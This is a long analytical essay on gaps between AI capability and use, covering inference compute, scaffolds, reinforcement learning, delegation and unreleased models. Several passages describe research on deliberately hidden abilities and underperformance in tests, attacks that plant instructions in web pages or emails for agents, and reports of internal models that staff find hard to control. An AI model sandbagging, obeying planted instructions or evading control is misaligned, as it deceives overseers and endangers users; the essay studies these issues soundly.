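The most thorough recent evidence on thinking time comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, on tasks in software, maths, medicine and other expert subjects. When a model's context filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and received feedback either on whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved, depending on the version of the test.

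Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on research-level maths, command-line tasks and a broad exam of expert knowledge. On a set of medical conversations, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The institute suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In some subjects, the version of the test with feedback also gives models help they would not get in real use, because a user with an unsolved problem has no answer key.

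For cybersecurity tasks, AISI expressed the difference as a time horizon at 80 percent success. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because the suite's longest task took 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026, but even a much smaller increase would be large for the price. In an earlier round of tests, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum at under $60. About 8 percent of the tasks in that round could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens, so testers who stopped there would have missed the ability to solve them.

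The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A tester who keeps to an old budget will underestimate the newest models most. But larger budgets bring diminishing returns. Each doubling in the earlier round added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the hardest tasks quickly become expensive to test.

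Scaffolds show the opposite trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best model in a simple loop (act, look at the result, repeat) with the best model in the best scaffold anyone had built, using a benchmark of software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffold increased the success rate by almost 40 percent. By late 2025, the two success rates were converging, though AISI notes that this may be because scores were approaching the maximum or because scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models.

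METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more direct test. Claude Code and Codex are the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and critics had suspected that METR's simpler, general-purpose scaffolds made models look worse than they were. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, compared their horizons with those from its own scaffolds, and resampled the results many times to check for chance differences. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Code barely changed its result. The two products may still be better for their intended purpose, because they mostly serve programmers who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks allow no human help.

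Weaker models can gain much more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.76 on average, and to 0.91 with the best scaffold. It isn't obvious that the small model had this ability all along. The paper describes the strong model as a "compiler of task competence", which suggests that some of these scaffolds may have supplied the ability, much like the French–English dictionary.

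### An ability that researchers hid themselves

None of these experiments can show how much ability remains undiscovered, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. They could tell how much they had recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

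In one case, a programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. For tasks that needed a long answer, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, and sometimes abilities hidden behind a different password.

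Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's answers recovered only part of the ability, though the results were better than that model's own. Without good examples, the researchers could often still recover most of the ability by rewarding good answers, provided that they could tell good answers from bad and the model's first attempts weren't too bad. Fine-tuning's dependence on good examples is a limitation in the most worrying case, an ability beyond that of any human expert, because nobody could write the examples.

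The result is reassuring about abilities that a small amount of training has hidden. It is weaker evidence about abilities that a model never learned to use, which may be more deeply hidden, although the researchers got broadly similar results with models that had the password from the start of their training. A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but found no evidence that they had tried it unprompted.

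### When training reveals an ability and when it creates one

A single solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so if a model can program after one example, it must have had the ability already. Longer training is harder to interpret because it could also teach new abilities. Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind much of the recent progress in maths and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

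Whether reinforcement learning reveals ability or creates it is partly a question about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained this way write solutions that the base model, the model before this training, could already produce. The range of problems that a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on, whereas training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did add new ability.

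Li and Liu's mathematics shows why reinforcement learning could have this effect. Developers usually reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. The best solution to that trade-off is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

Here R is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2 (an invented value). Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 1 percent of the time is now right 60 percent of the time, which looks like a new ability. The same multiplier raises a success rate of one in a billion to only about one in seven million, which is still too low for anyone to notice.

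In practice the second case is worse. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a base model's text has to change to recover the gain from reinforcement learning. Their small base model solved 10.0 percent of 120 competition maths problems in one attempt, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3 percent. They let the base model write, but whenever the two models ranked different next tokens highest, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions were made at about 4 percent of positions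 and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to recover 35 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that training only reveals abilities the base model already had. The base model wrote 96 percent of the text, but the method consulted the trained model at every step, and simple rules such as inserting the word "Wait" did not work as well. A chess player who takes a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of fifty also chooses 96 percent of the moves. We wouldn't say that the player had been a grandmaster all along, because knowing what to do at the turning points is a large part of the skill.

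Cai and colleagues make the best case here that training can create new ability. They gave five small models 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of their ability, fine-tuned them on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts usually counts as unsolvable in this test, and 20 worked solutions a round seem too few to teach much mathematics, so the method may have made very rare solutions more common instead of creating new ability.

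*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it solves the problem about 12 percent of the time. Before training, the model could already do each step some of the time, but it had almost no chance of solving the whole problem in a realistic number of attempts.

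Whether an ability was revealed or created depends on the budget and on whether the ability is the step or the whole task. I would call it revealed if the original model shows it within the budget of an ordinary tester or attacker, and created otherwise.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents gave base models a small amount of training for various tests. The best agent raised a model's score for calling other software in the correct format from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. On hard science questions, almost all the trained models scored below the 25 percent that guessing would give, and on competition maths they reached only about 5 percent. Some of these low scores were due to poor training, since the developers' own versions of the models did far better overall. But the pattern makes sense if a little training can teach a model the form of an answer much more easily than the knowledge behind it.

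### Whether adding agency brought a sudden gain

Some claims about hidden ability concerned agency, the ability to make a long plan and carry it out. In 2023, the forum post *The Agency Overhang* argued that GPT-4 was already better than people at many short tasks but could do little that took many steps. It said the missing ability might arrive suddenly during training, or over weeks or months as people improved scaffolds such as AutoGPT, a program in which GPT-4 set its own sub-tasks. The post recommended pausing large training runs and doing cautious research on weaker models, rather than building agents quickly to use up the overhang. One reader who had tested AutoGPT expected a longer context and small refinements to be enough to supply the missing ability.

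Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast under the name "unhobbling". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, models have a great deal of latent ability that simple changes can unlock, as chain of thought did. Aschenbrenner expected such changes, mainly longer contexts, more thinking time and full use of a computer, to turn chatbots into agents by 2027. These improvements would come on top of roughly threefold yearly gains from more computing and another threefold from better algorithms.

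Models took years to become agents. AISI found that the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks of an hour or more in late 2023, and more than 40 percent by mid-2025. Models reached week-long tasks only in 2026, and these models were much newer than GPT-4.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the new models rather than from better scaffolds around old ones. AISI gave several generations of models the same budget of 10 million tokens to attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in early 2026. If GPT-4o had been a capable agent that only needed more time, it should have completed more steps with 10 million tokens.

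*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a likely explanation, though only as a hypothesis. Developers now train models inside a programming loop and reward them for planning, running code and fixing errors over many turns. Models trained this way do work that scaffolds used to do, and adding more structure around a capable model often makes the model perform worse.

Aschenbrenner's date therefore looks about right, but the idea that models already had most of the ability to act as agents looks doubtful. Developing that ability took several generations of models and a great deal of training. Those models also differ from GPT-4 in size, data and design, so their progress can't show exactly how much undemonstrated ability GPT-4 had. A better test would be to give the original GPT-4 the agent training of 2026 and measure how well it performs.

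## Overhang as a gap between what models can do and how they are used

A model's ability can go unused even after testers have found it and a company has started selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about this kind of overhang in early 2026, but they measured it in very different ways.

### Three definitions from OpenAI

OpenAI used "capability overhang" in three senses within four days. In an essay on 18 January 2026, the term meant the value gap, between what models can do and the benefit people get from them. In a report on 21 January, it meant the use gap, between what models can do and what typical users do with them. The same day, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) presented the report to governments and described an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". George Osborne, a former British chancellor of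 the exchequer, heads OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments.

Osborne's version compares some users with others, not with what the models can do, so the gap would be zero if everyone used AI equally badly.

One of these gaps can close while others remain. Suppose every building firm in a country learned to use AI as well as the best firm does. Osborne's overhang would disappear within that industry, but a use gap would remain if the best firm used only a fraction of what the models can do. The value gap would also remain if the firms mostly used AI to write longer bids for the same contracts, because they would all be using it heavily without being any better off.

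People can also get a lot of value while using very little of a model's ability. OpenAI's report describes Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics have about 4,300 patients. She set up versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines, and she checks and personalises each draft. This saves her an estimated third of her time. Drafting a letter from a guideline probably takes far less ability than the models had in January 2026, so her use gap may be nearly as wide as that of a doctor who gets nothing from AI.

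### Counting reasoning tokens

OpenAI measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to work through a question before it answers. The report calls this "thinking capabilities". A model usually writes more reasoning tokens for a harder question, so OpenAI treats their number as a sign of how deeply someone uses AI. The comparison covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

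The user at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many of these tokens as those in the lagging ones. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many on average as the typical subscriber, even excluding Codex, the programming tool its engineers mainly use.

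A good part of the sevenfold difference comes from some people using ChatGPT more often. Power users used almost three times as many tokens per message, so they must also have sent a little over twice as many messages (7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3). Only the difference in tokens per message has much to do with how hard the questions were. Similarly, OpenAI employees used more than five times as many tokens per message and sent up to three times as many messages. The employeesʼ figure also seems to compare an average with a median. A few very heavy users can pull an average far above the median, so the typical employee may be much closer to the typical subscriber than the figure suggests.

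All these ratios compare users with one another, so they measure inequality. They can't show how far anyone is from the limit of what the models can do. Suppose the median subscriber uses 10,000 reasoning tokens a month and the power user 70,000 (invented figures). If OpenAI releases a much better model and nobody changes their habits, the gap between what the models can do and how they are used grows, but the ratio stays at 7. It also stays at 7 if every subscriber doubles their use. If instead the power users drop to 10,000 tokens while the median stays the same, the ratio falls to 1, and by this measure the overhang has closed even though nobody uses AI better than before.

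OpenAI partly concedes this in a footnote to the report, calling the comparison "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't accurately measure the ceiling of the tools' abilities, but saying it still gives a grounded picture of the gap in how people use ChatGPT. The comparison is fair as a description of inequality, but the report defines the overhang as a distance from what the tools can do, which the comparison does not measure.

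The report also argues that its figures understate the overhang, because they leave out people on more expensive plans and customers who connect their own software to the models. This would follow if using more tokens always brought a person closer to the limit of what the models can do. But a muddled question can lead to more reasoning than a clear one, and a better model may solve the same problem with less reasoning. The median subscriber is very unlikely to be at the limit already, so a use gap almost certainly exists, but the token counts don't measure its size.

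In the comparison between countries, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries, which Osborne took to mean that income alone doesn't explain the gap. But $20 a month is a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so Pakistanis who subscribe may be unusually keen, as OpenAI's note on its methods acknowledges. A country could rank first because only its most enthusiastic users pay, even if most of its people never use AI.

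heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, made several further objections. The German technology news site accepts that AI can make a firm more productive, but points out that the number of reasoning tokens doesn't show that it has, let alone that the tokens were the cause. People in a country that seems to lag may be using other companies' models, which OpenAI can't see. OpenAI also reports that 19 percent of the active users on its business plan have never used data analysis. Some of them, heise suggests, may have no data to analyse. And the main beneficiary of more use would be OpenAI, which the report doesn't mention, although it goes on to offer governments help with schools, health care and cybersecurity.

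OpenAI's commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong. Its best evidence on productivity is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features also reported saving more time. Time saved is a much closer measure of productivity than a count of tokens. But the workers estimated the savings themselves, and the correlation could arise because the features suit some jobs better than others. An analyst who spends all day in spreadsheets will use the data analysis feature a lot and save a lot of time, while a receptionist who starts using it may save none. To test whether the features themselves save time, researchers could teach them to a random half of a workforce and time everyone's work.

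The report also cites GDPval, which is a better starting point for measuring the use gap. GDPval is OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and GPT-5.2 met the standard of experts in about 70 percent of cases. Researchers could compare ability and use on the same scale by measuring what share of those tasks people in the 44 occupations give to a model.

### How long an agent works without a person

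Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) introduced the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but don't use. The main evidence comes from programmers' use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Programmers often let a model act for many steps at a time. Anthropic measured "turns", which start when Claude begins to work and end when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

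Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was roughly stable.

Turn length grew smoothly during those months, even as Anthropic released new models. If the models' ability had been the only limit, turn length should have jumped with each better model. Anthropic infers that experienced users also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product itself improved. On this reading, the model that worked for 25 minutes in October could already have worked for longer if users had let it.

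The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on several assumptions. If people switch to a new model over several weeks, a sudden rise in ability will look gradual in the data. Improvements to the software around the model, which Anthropic says happen daily, can also make the whole system more capable, so ability could have grown smoothly with no surplus for users to discover. The length of a turn is also a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a model that splits a job among several copies of itself may finish sooner still, so turns could get shorter while people delegate more. Some turns are also long only because Claude is stuck. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

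From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which brought in many different kinds of work, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. Both reasons are plausible, and both weaken the earlier inference. If a change in users or their tasks can shorten the longest turns without any model getting worse, a similar change could have lengthened them in the autumn without revealing any hidden ability. Some of the rise to 45 minutes may have happened because programmers had more free time in December.

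Anthropic also has evidence from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest category of task doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff were giving it more freedom and getting better results. But better models would produce the same pattern, so this evidence doesn't show whether staff were using more of the ability Claude Code already had or the models had improved.

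The figures on experience are more useful for that purpose. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Some of this increase is probably because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach their 750th session. Users also had to approve each action by hand by default, and it takes time to discover that this setting can be changed. Even so, new and experienced users had the same product over the same months, so differences in the models can't easily explain the gap.

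### Why five hours minus 42 minutes is not an overhang

Comparing task length with turn length is not a reliable way to measure the deployment overhang. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time of Anthropic's study, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The difference of more than four hours isn't necessarily unused ability, because the first figure is the time a person needs and the second is the time Claude spent on a turn.

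But the five hours are a person's working time, and the 42 minutes are the machine's. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn does 4.9 hours of human work, and the gap is roughly zero. If it works only twice as fast, the turn does 1.4 hours of human work, and the gap is about three and a half hours. The gap can't be estimated without knowing the agent's speed on these particular tasks.

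The two figures also measure different things. METR's tests allow no human help and have no consequences outside the test. A turn in Claude Code may end because the model asks which of two designs the user prefers, and the work then continues in the next turn, so three turns in a row could complete one long task. Anthropic explains most of this and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. But it writes in the main text that "together they suggest" that models get less latitude than they could handle. That may well be true, but the comparison with METR adds little support for it. A proper comparison would estimate how long a person would need for the tasks people give Claude Code, and how often Claude Code completes them.

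### Better products and better-informed users

Two later publications examine what keeps the gap open. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. By this measure, people already delegate a great deal and mostly keep the choice of goal for themselves.

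How much users delegate depends strongly on how well they know the task. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notice when it gets a case wrong. In a typical novice's session, each request led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert's session.

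The experts' sessions also went better. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if it seemed to achieve the user's aim and there was hard evidence, such as software that passed its tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, and people with intermediate knowledge or better in 28 to 33 percent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad type of occupation. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, which is a weakness because a smooth session may make its user look more knowledgeable.

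If the result holds, some of the use gap comes from what users know about their own subject, which a course on writing prompts won't fix. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. Not knowing how to program has also become a much lower barrier. Among sessions that produced code, people in every large occupational group came within seven percentage points of software engineers' rate of verified success.

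Other barriers are in the product. People in the industry sometimes use the term "product overhang" when a model can do something but the software around it makes the ability hard to use. For example, Claude Code's old default required users to approve actions one by one, which can mean dozens or hundreds of approvals in a single project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most subscription plans have used an automated check instead since 14 August. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

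This change let the agent work longer without interruption and didn't require a better coding model, so whether someone uses an ability can depend on the company's default settings. If the February measurement were repeated now, it would count many beginners as approving everything automatically on their first day, even though they trust the tool no more than beginners did a year ago.

### When less autonomy is the right choice

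People may have good reasons to give a model less freedom than it could handle, because models make mistakes and finding them takes time. The term "overhang" can obscure this by suggesting that people ought to close the gap.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task. If she gives it to a model, she spends c hours on the instructions and on checking the result, and the model succeeds with probability p. When it fails, she usually notices and does the task herself. With probability m she misses the failure, and putting the damage right later costs L hours. On average the task then takes her:

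hours with AI = c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × h + m × L]

Suppose a worker has a task that would take her five hours alone. Using a model takes her an hour of instructions and checking, and the model succeeds half the time (all the numbers here are invented). If she catches every failure and then does the task herself, she spends 3.5 hours on average, which saves her an hour and a half. If she misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure loses her 40 hours, the average rises to 5.25 hours and she would do better to work alone. If the model succeeded 80 percent of the time, the average would be 2.7 hours even with the missed failures, and she should use it.

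So the longest tasks it makes sense to delegate to a model can be much shorter than its 50 percent time horizon. By the ratio Kwa and colleagues found, a model that succeeds on five-hour tasks 50 percent of the time would reach 80 percent only on tasks of 50 to 75 minutes. Someone who gives it nothing longer than an hour may be judging it quite accurately, even though comparing that limit with the five-hour figure would suggest four hours of unused ability.

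The effort needed to check a model's work varies a lot between professions. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer who wants to be sure that a contract has no loopholes may need almost as much time, and the same expertise, as if she had written it herself. Anthropic's February study gives this as a reason why trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance. In its sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field for more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws the same contrast. One could call the low use in law and medicine a huge overhang, but it could also be roughly how much careful lawyers and doctors should have been using the models of early 2026.

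There is evidence that users exercise judgement. As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical information or a correction. Claude Code also stops on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of these stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches. Stopping reduces the agent's autonomy but also makes it less likely to build the wrong thing.

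Other evidence suggests that much of the caution achieves little. By August, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, so they were willing to say no when they thought about what they were reading. Anthropic concludes that many people approve permission requests out of habit, although the approval rate alone could mean only that 97 percent of the requests were harmless. A quarter of sessions started with the checks switched off. If people approve requests by reflex, the approval step takes time without making anything safer, and removing it closes part of the gap without reducing safety.

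Other companies' agents don't get closer supervision on harder work either. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each of thousands of steps is impractical, so people may be supervising where it is easy rather than where it is most useful. Some probably give agents too little freedom on small jobs and too much on large ones.

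Only 0.8 percent of the actions in that sample seemed to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. People may be too careful, since they could undo nearly all of the possible mistakes. But the figure may be low because people keep agents away from anything they couldn't undo, in which case it isn't evidence that they are too careful.

The most serious risks may not show up in averages. An agent that reads web pages and emails may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in them. The independent software developer Simon Willison predicted that programming agents would suffer a disaster of this kind in 2026, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Anthropic has since published an outside evaluation in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison would love to believe that the problem is solved, but 720 failed attempts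 can't rule out a rare success, and one success could cost a company more than years of faster programming had saved. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand.

None of these studies measures how much of the use gap people would be better off closing and how much they are right to leave open. To do that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen users tools with more autonomy and measure both the time saved and the errors that followed. Until then, the size of the gap is very weak evidence of how much anyone is losing.

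### Models that outsiders cannot use

People can only underuse models they have access to. By the end of 2026, the strongest models were available only inside the companies that built them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff have found these models difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and many no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Some think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

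Outsiders can see part of this release gap. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that the internal models are extremely good at mathematics, but they don't show how far ahead the models are in other areas. A model could be years ahead at proofs and only slightly better at planning a marketing campaign.

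They also can't show how much of the difference comes from the model. A company can run its own model on a task for far longer than a customer would pay for, and assign its best engineers to the scaffold. Some of what looks like a release gap may therefore be an elicitation gap, which outsiders could close by spending more on the models they already have. Outsiders could tell the two apart only by testing the internal and public models on the same tasks with the same budget.

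Anthropic recently made the release gap a deliberate policy. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains the reasoning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk from a model depends on its developer's choices, including which safeguards to build and whether to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He wants AI development to slow down but considers a complete stop impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian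 states might then build powerful AI first.

A company that keeps developing models while holding back their release widens the release gap. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which has the opposite effect because it slows the improvement of the company's internal models. The two decisions are easy to confuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions release in its headline but is mainly about the delay in training.

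A pause in releases can widen the release gap while narrowing the use gap. For example, a company's best internal model might handle 40-hour tasks and its best public model 16-hour tasks, while customers give the public model only 4-hour tasks. The release gap is then 24 hours and the use gap is 12. Six months later, the company has released nothing new, but its internal model can handle 80-hour tasks and customers are giving the public model 8-hour tasks. The release gap has grown to 64 hours and the use gap has shrunk to 8. Whether the "deployment overhang" grew during the pause depends on which gap the speaker means by the phrase.

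The two gaps also have different causes. The use gap comes from millions of people's habits, doubts and incomplete knowledge of the tools, and it is hard to say how much of it anyone intended. The release gap is mostly a decision by a few executives, who can explain it and may have good reasons. If a model can break into computer systems and its developer has no reliable way to stop people from using it for that, the release gap protects people from that misuse.

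Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's own staff still work with it. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use permanently. That would leave the developers with the models' benefits and any risks of running them internally. Mills mentions a compromise in which outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might then get the results of a powerful model's work without being able to use the model for anything else.

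The similar phrase "deployment lag" means something different. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses it for a compulsory wait between building a model and using it for AI research. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. The rule would apply only to work on future models, so there could in principle be a deployment lag but no release gap. A company could sell a model to the public on the day it was finished and still have to wait two weeks before its own researchers could use it to build the next one.

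## Diffusion lag: how long adoption and its effects take

Economists were measuring how slowly technologies spread long before anyone wrote about overhangs in AI. They use "lag" to mean any of four delays, and the same technology can have a short delay of one kind and a long delay of another.

After a new AI system goes on sale, four delays can be measured at an accounting firm. First use comes when someone at the firm tries the system, majority use when most of the accountants have it, and intensive use when they rely on it for much of the work it can do. Output changes when the firm completes more audits with the same staff. The same delays apply to a country, with firms in place of accountants.

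Economists call the share of potential users who have adopted a technology the extensive margin, and how much each adopter uses it the intensive margin. OpenAI's counts of reasoning tokens, for example, measure only the intensive margin.

### A slow start followed by a fast middle

The usual description of the extensive margin is an S-shaped curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace it to Zvi Griliches, who fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed among farmers in the American Midwest. The formula is:

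Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t, L is the share who eventually will, r sets how fast adoption spreads, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half of L. In an invented example, L is 100%, r is 0.5 a year and m is year 10.

| Year | Share who have adopted | Growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.9 |
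| 6 | 11.9% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 14 | 88.1% | 5.2 |
| 18 | 98.2% | 0.9 |

Adoption is 14 times as fast in year 10 as in year 2, although r never changes. The growth rate is r × Y × (1 − Y/L), so it depends on how many users there are to learn from and how many people have yet to adopt. Adoption is slow in year 2 because there are very few users to learn from. The example includes no barriers or stored-up demand, although someone who saw only years 6 to 10 might conclude that a barrier had fallen and released years of demand.

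A real backlog would make adoption fastest at the start, when the S-curve is slowest. Suppose every firm wanted the technology from the beginning, a ban kept it out until year 8, and half of the remaining firms then adopted it each year. Adoption would go from zero to 50 percent in the first year after the ban, to 75 percent in the second, and to 87.5 percent in the third.

The S shape alone doesn't show why people waited. Fink and colleagues describe several theories that could explain it. In one, adoption spreads like an epidemic as people learn from users. In another, firms differ in size and skills, so some have reason to adopt much earlier than others. If the rest adopt gradually as the price falls, then cost was a barrier from the start and slowly shrank.

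Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the curve also fails when the data include how much people use a technology. That makes sense for something like electricity, because a household gets connected only once but can go on adding appliances for decades.

### Forty-five years on average

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of how long countries take to adopt technologies. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A few very long delays pull this average up. In a 2008 version of the paper, the mean was 47 years but the median was only 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took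 less than 15 years.

Records often don't show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from how the technology's use later grew. Use grows quickly soon after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted it recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method puts adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But in almost a third of cases, the estimated date was more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn left those cases out.

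Newer technologies spread faster. In the 2008 version, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology can't have started it. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever. Fink and colleagues date personal computers to 1973 and put their average lag at 14 years. If the lag kept shrinking from there by 4.3 years a decade, it would reach zero for technologies invented after about 2006.

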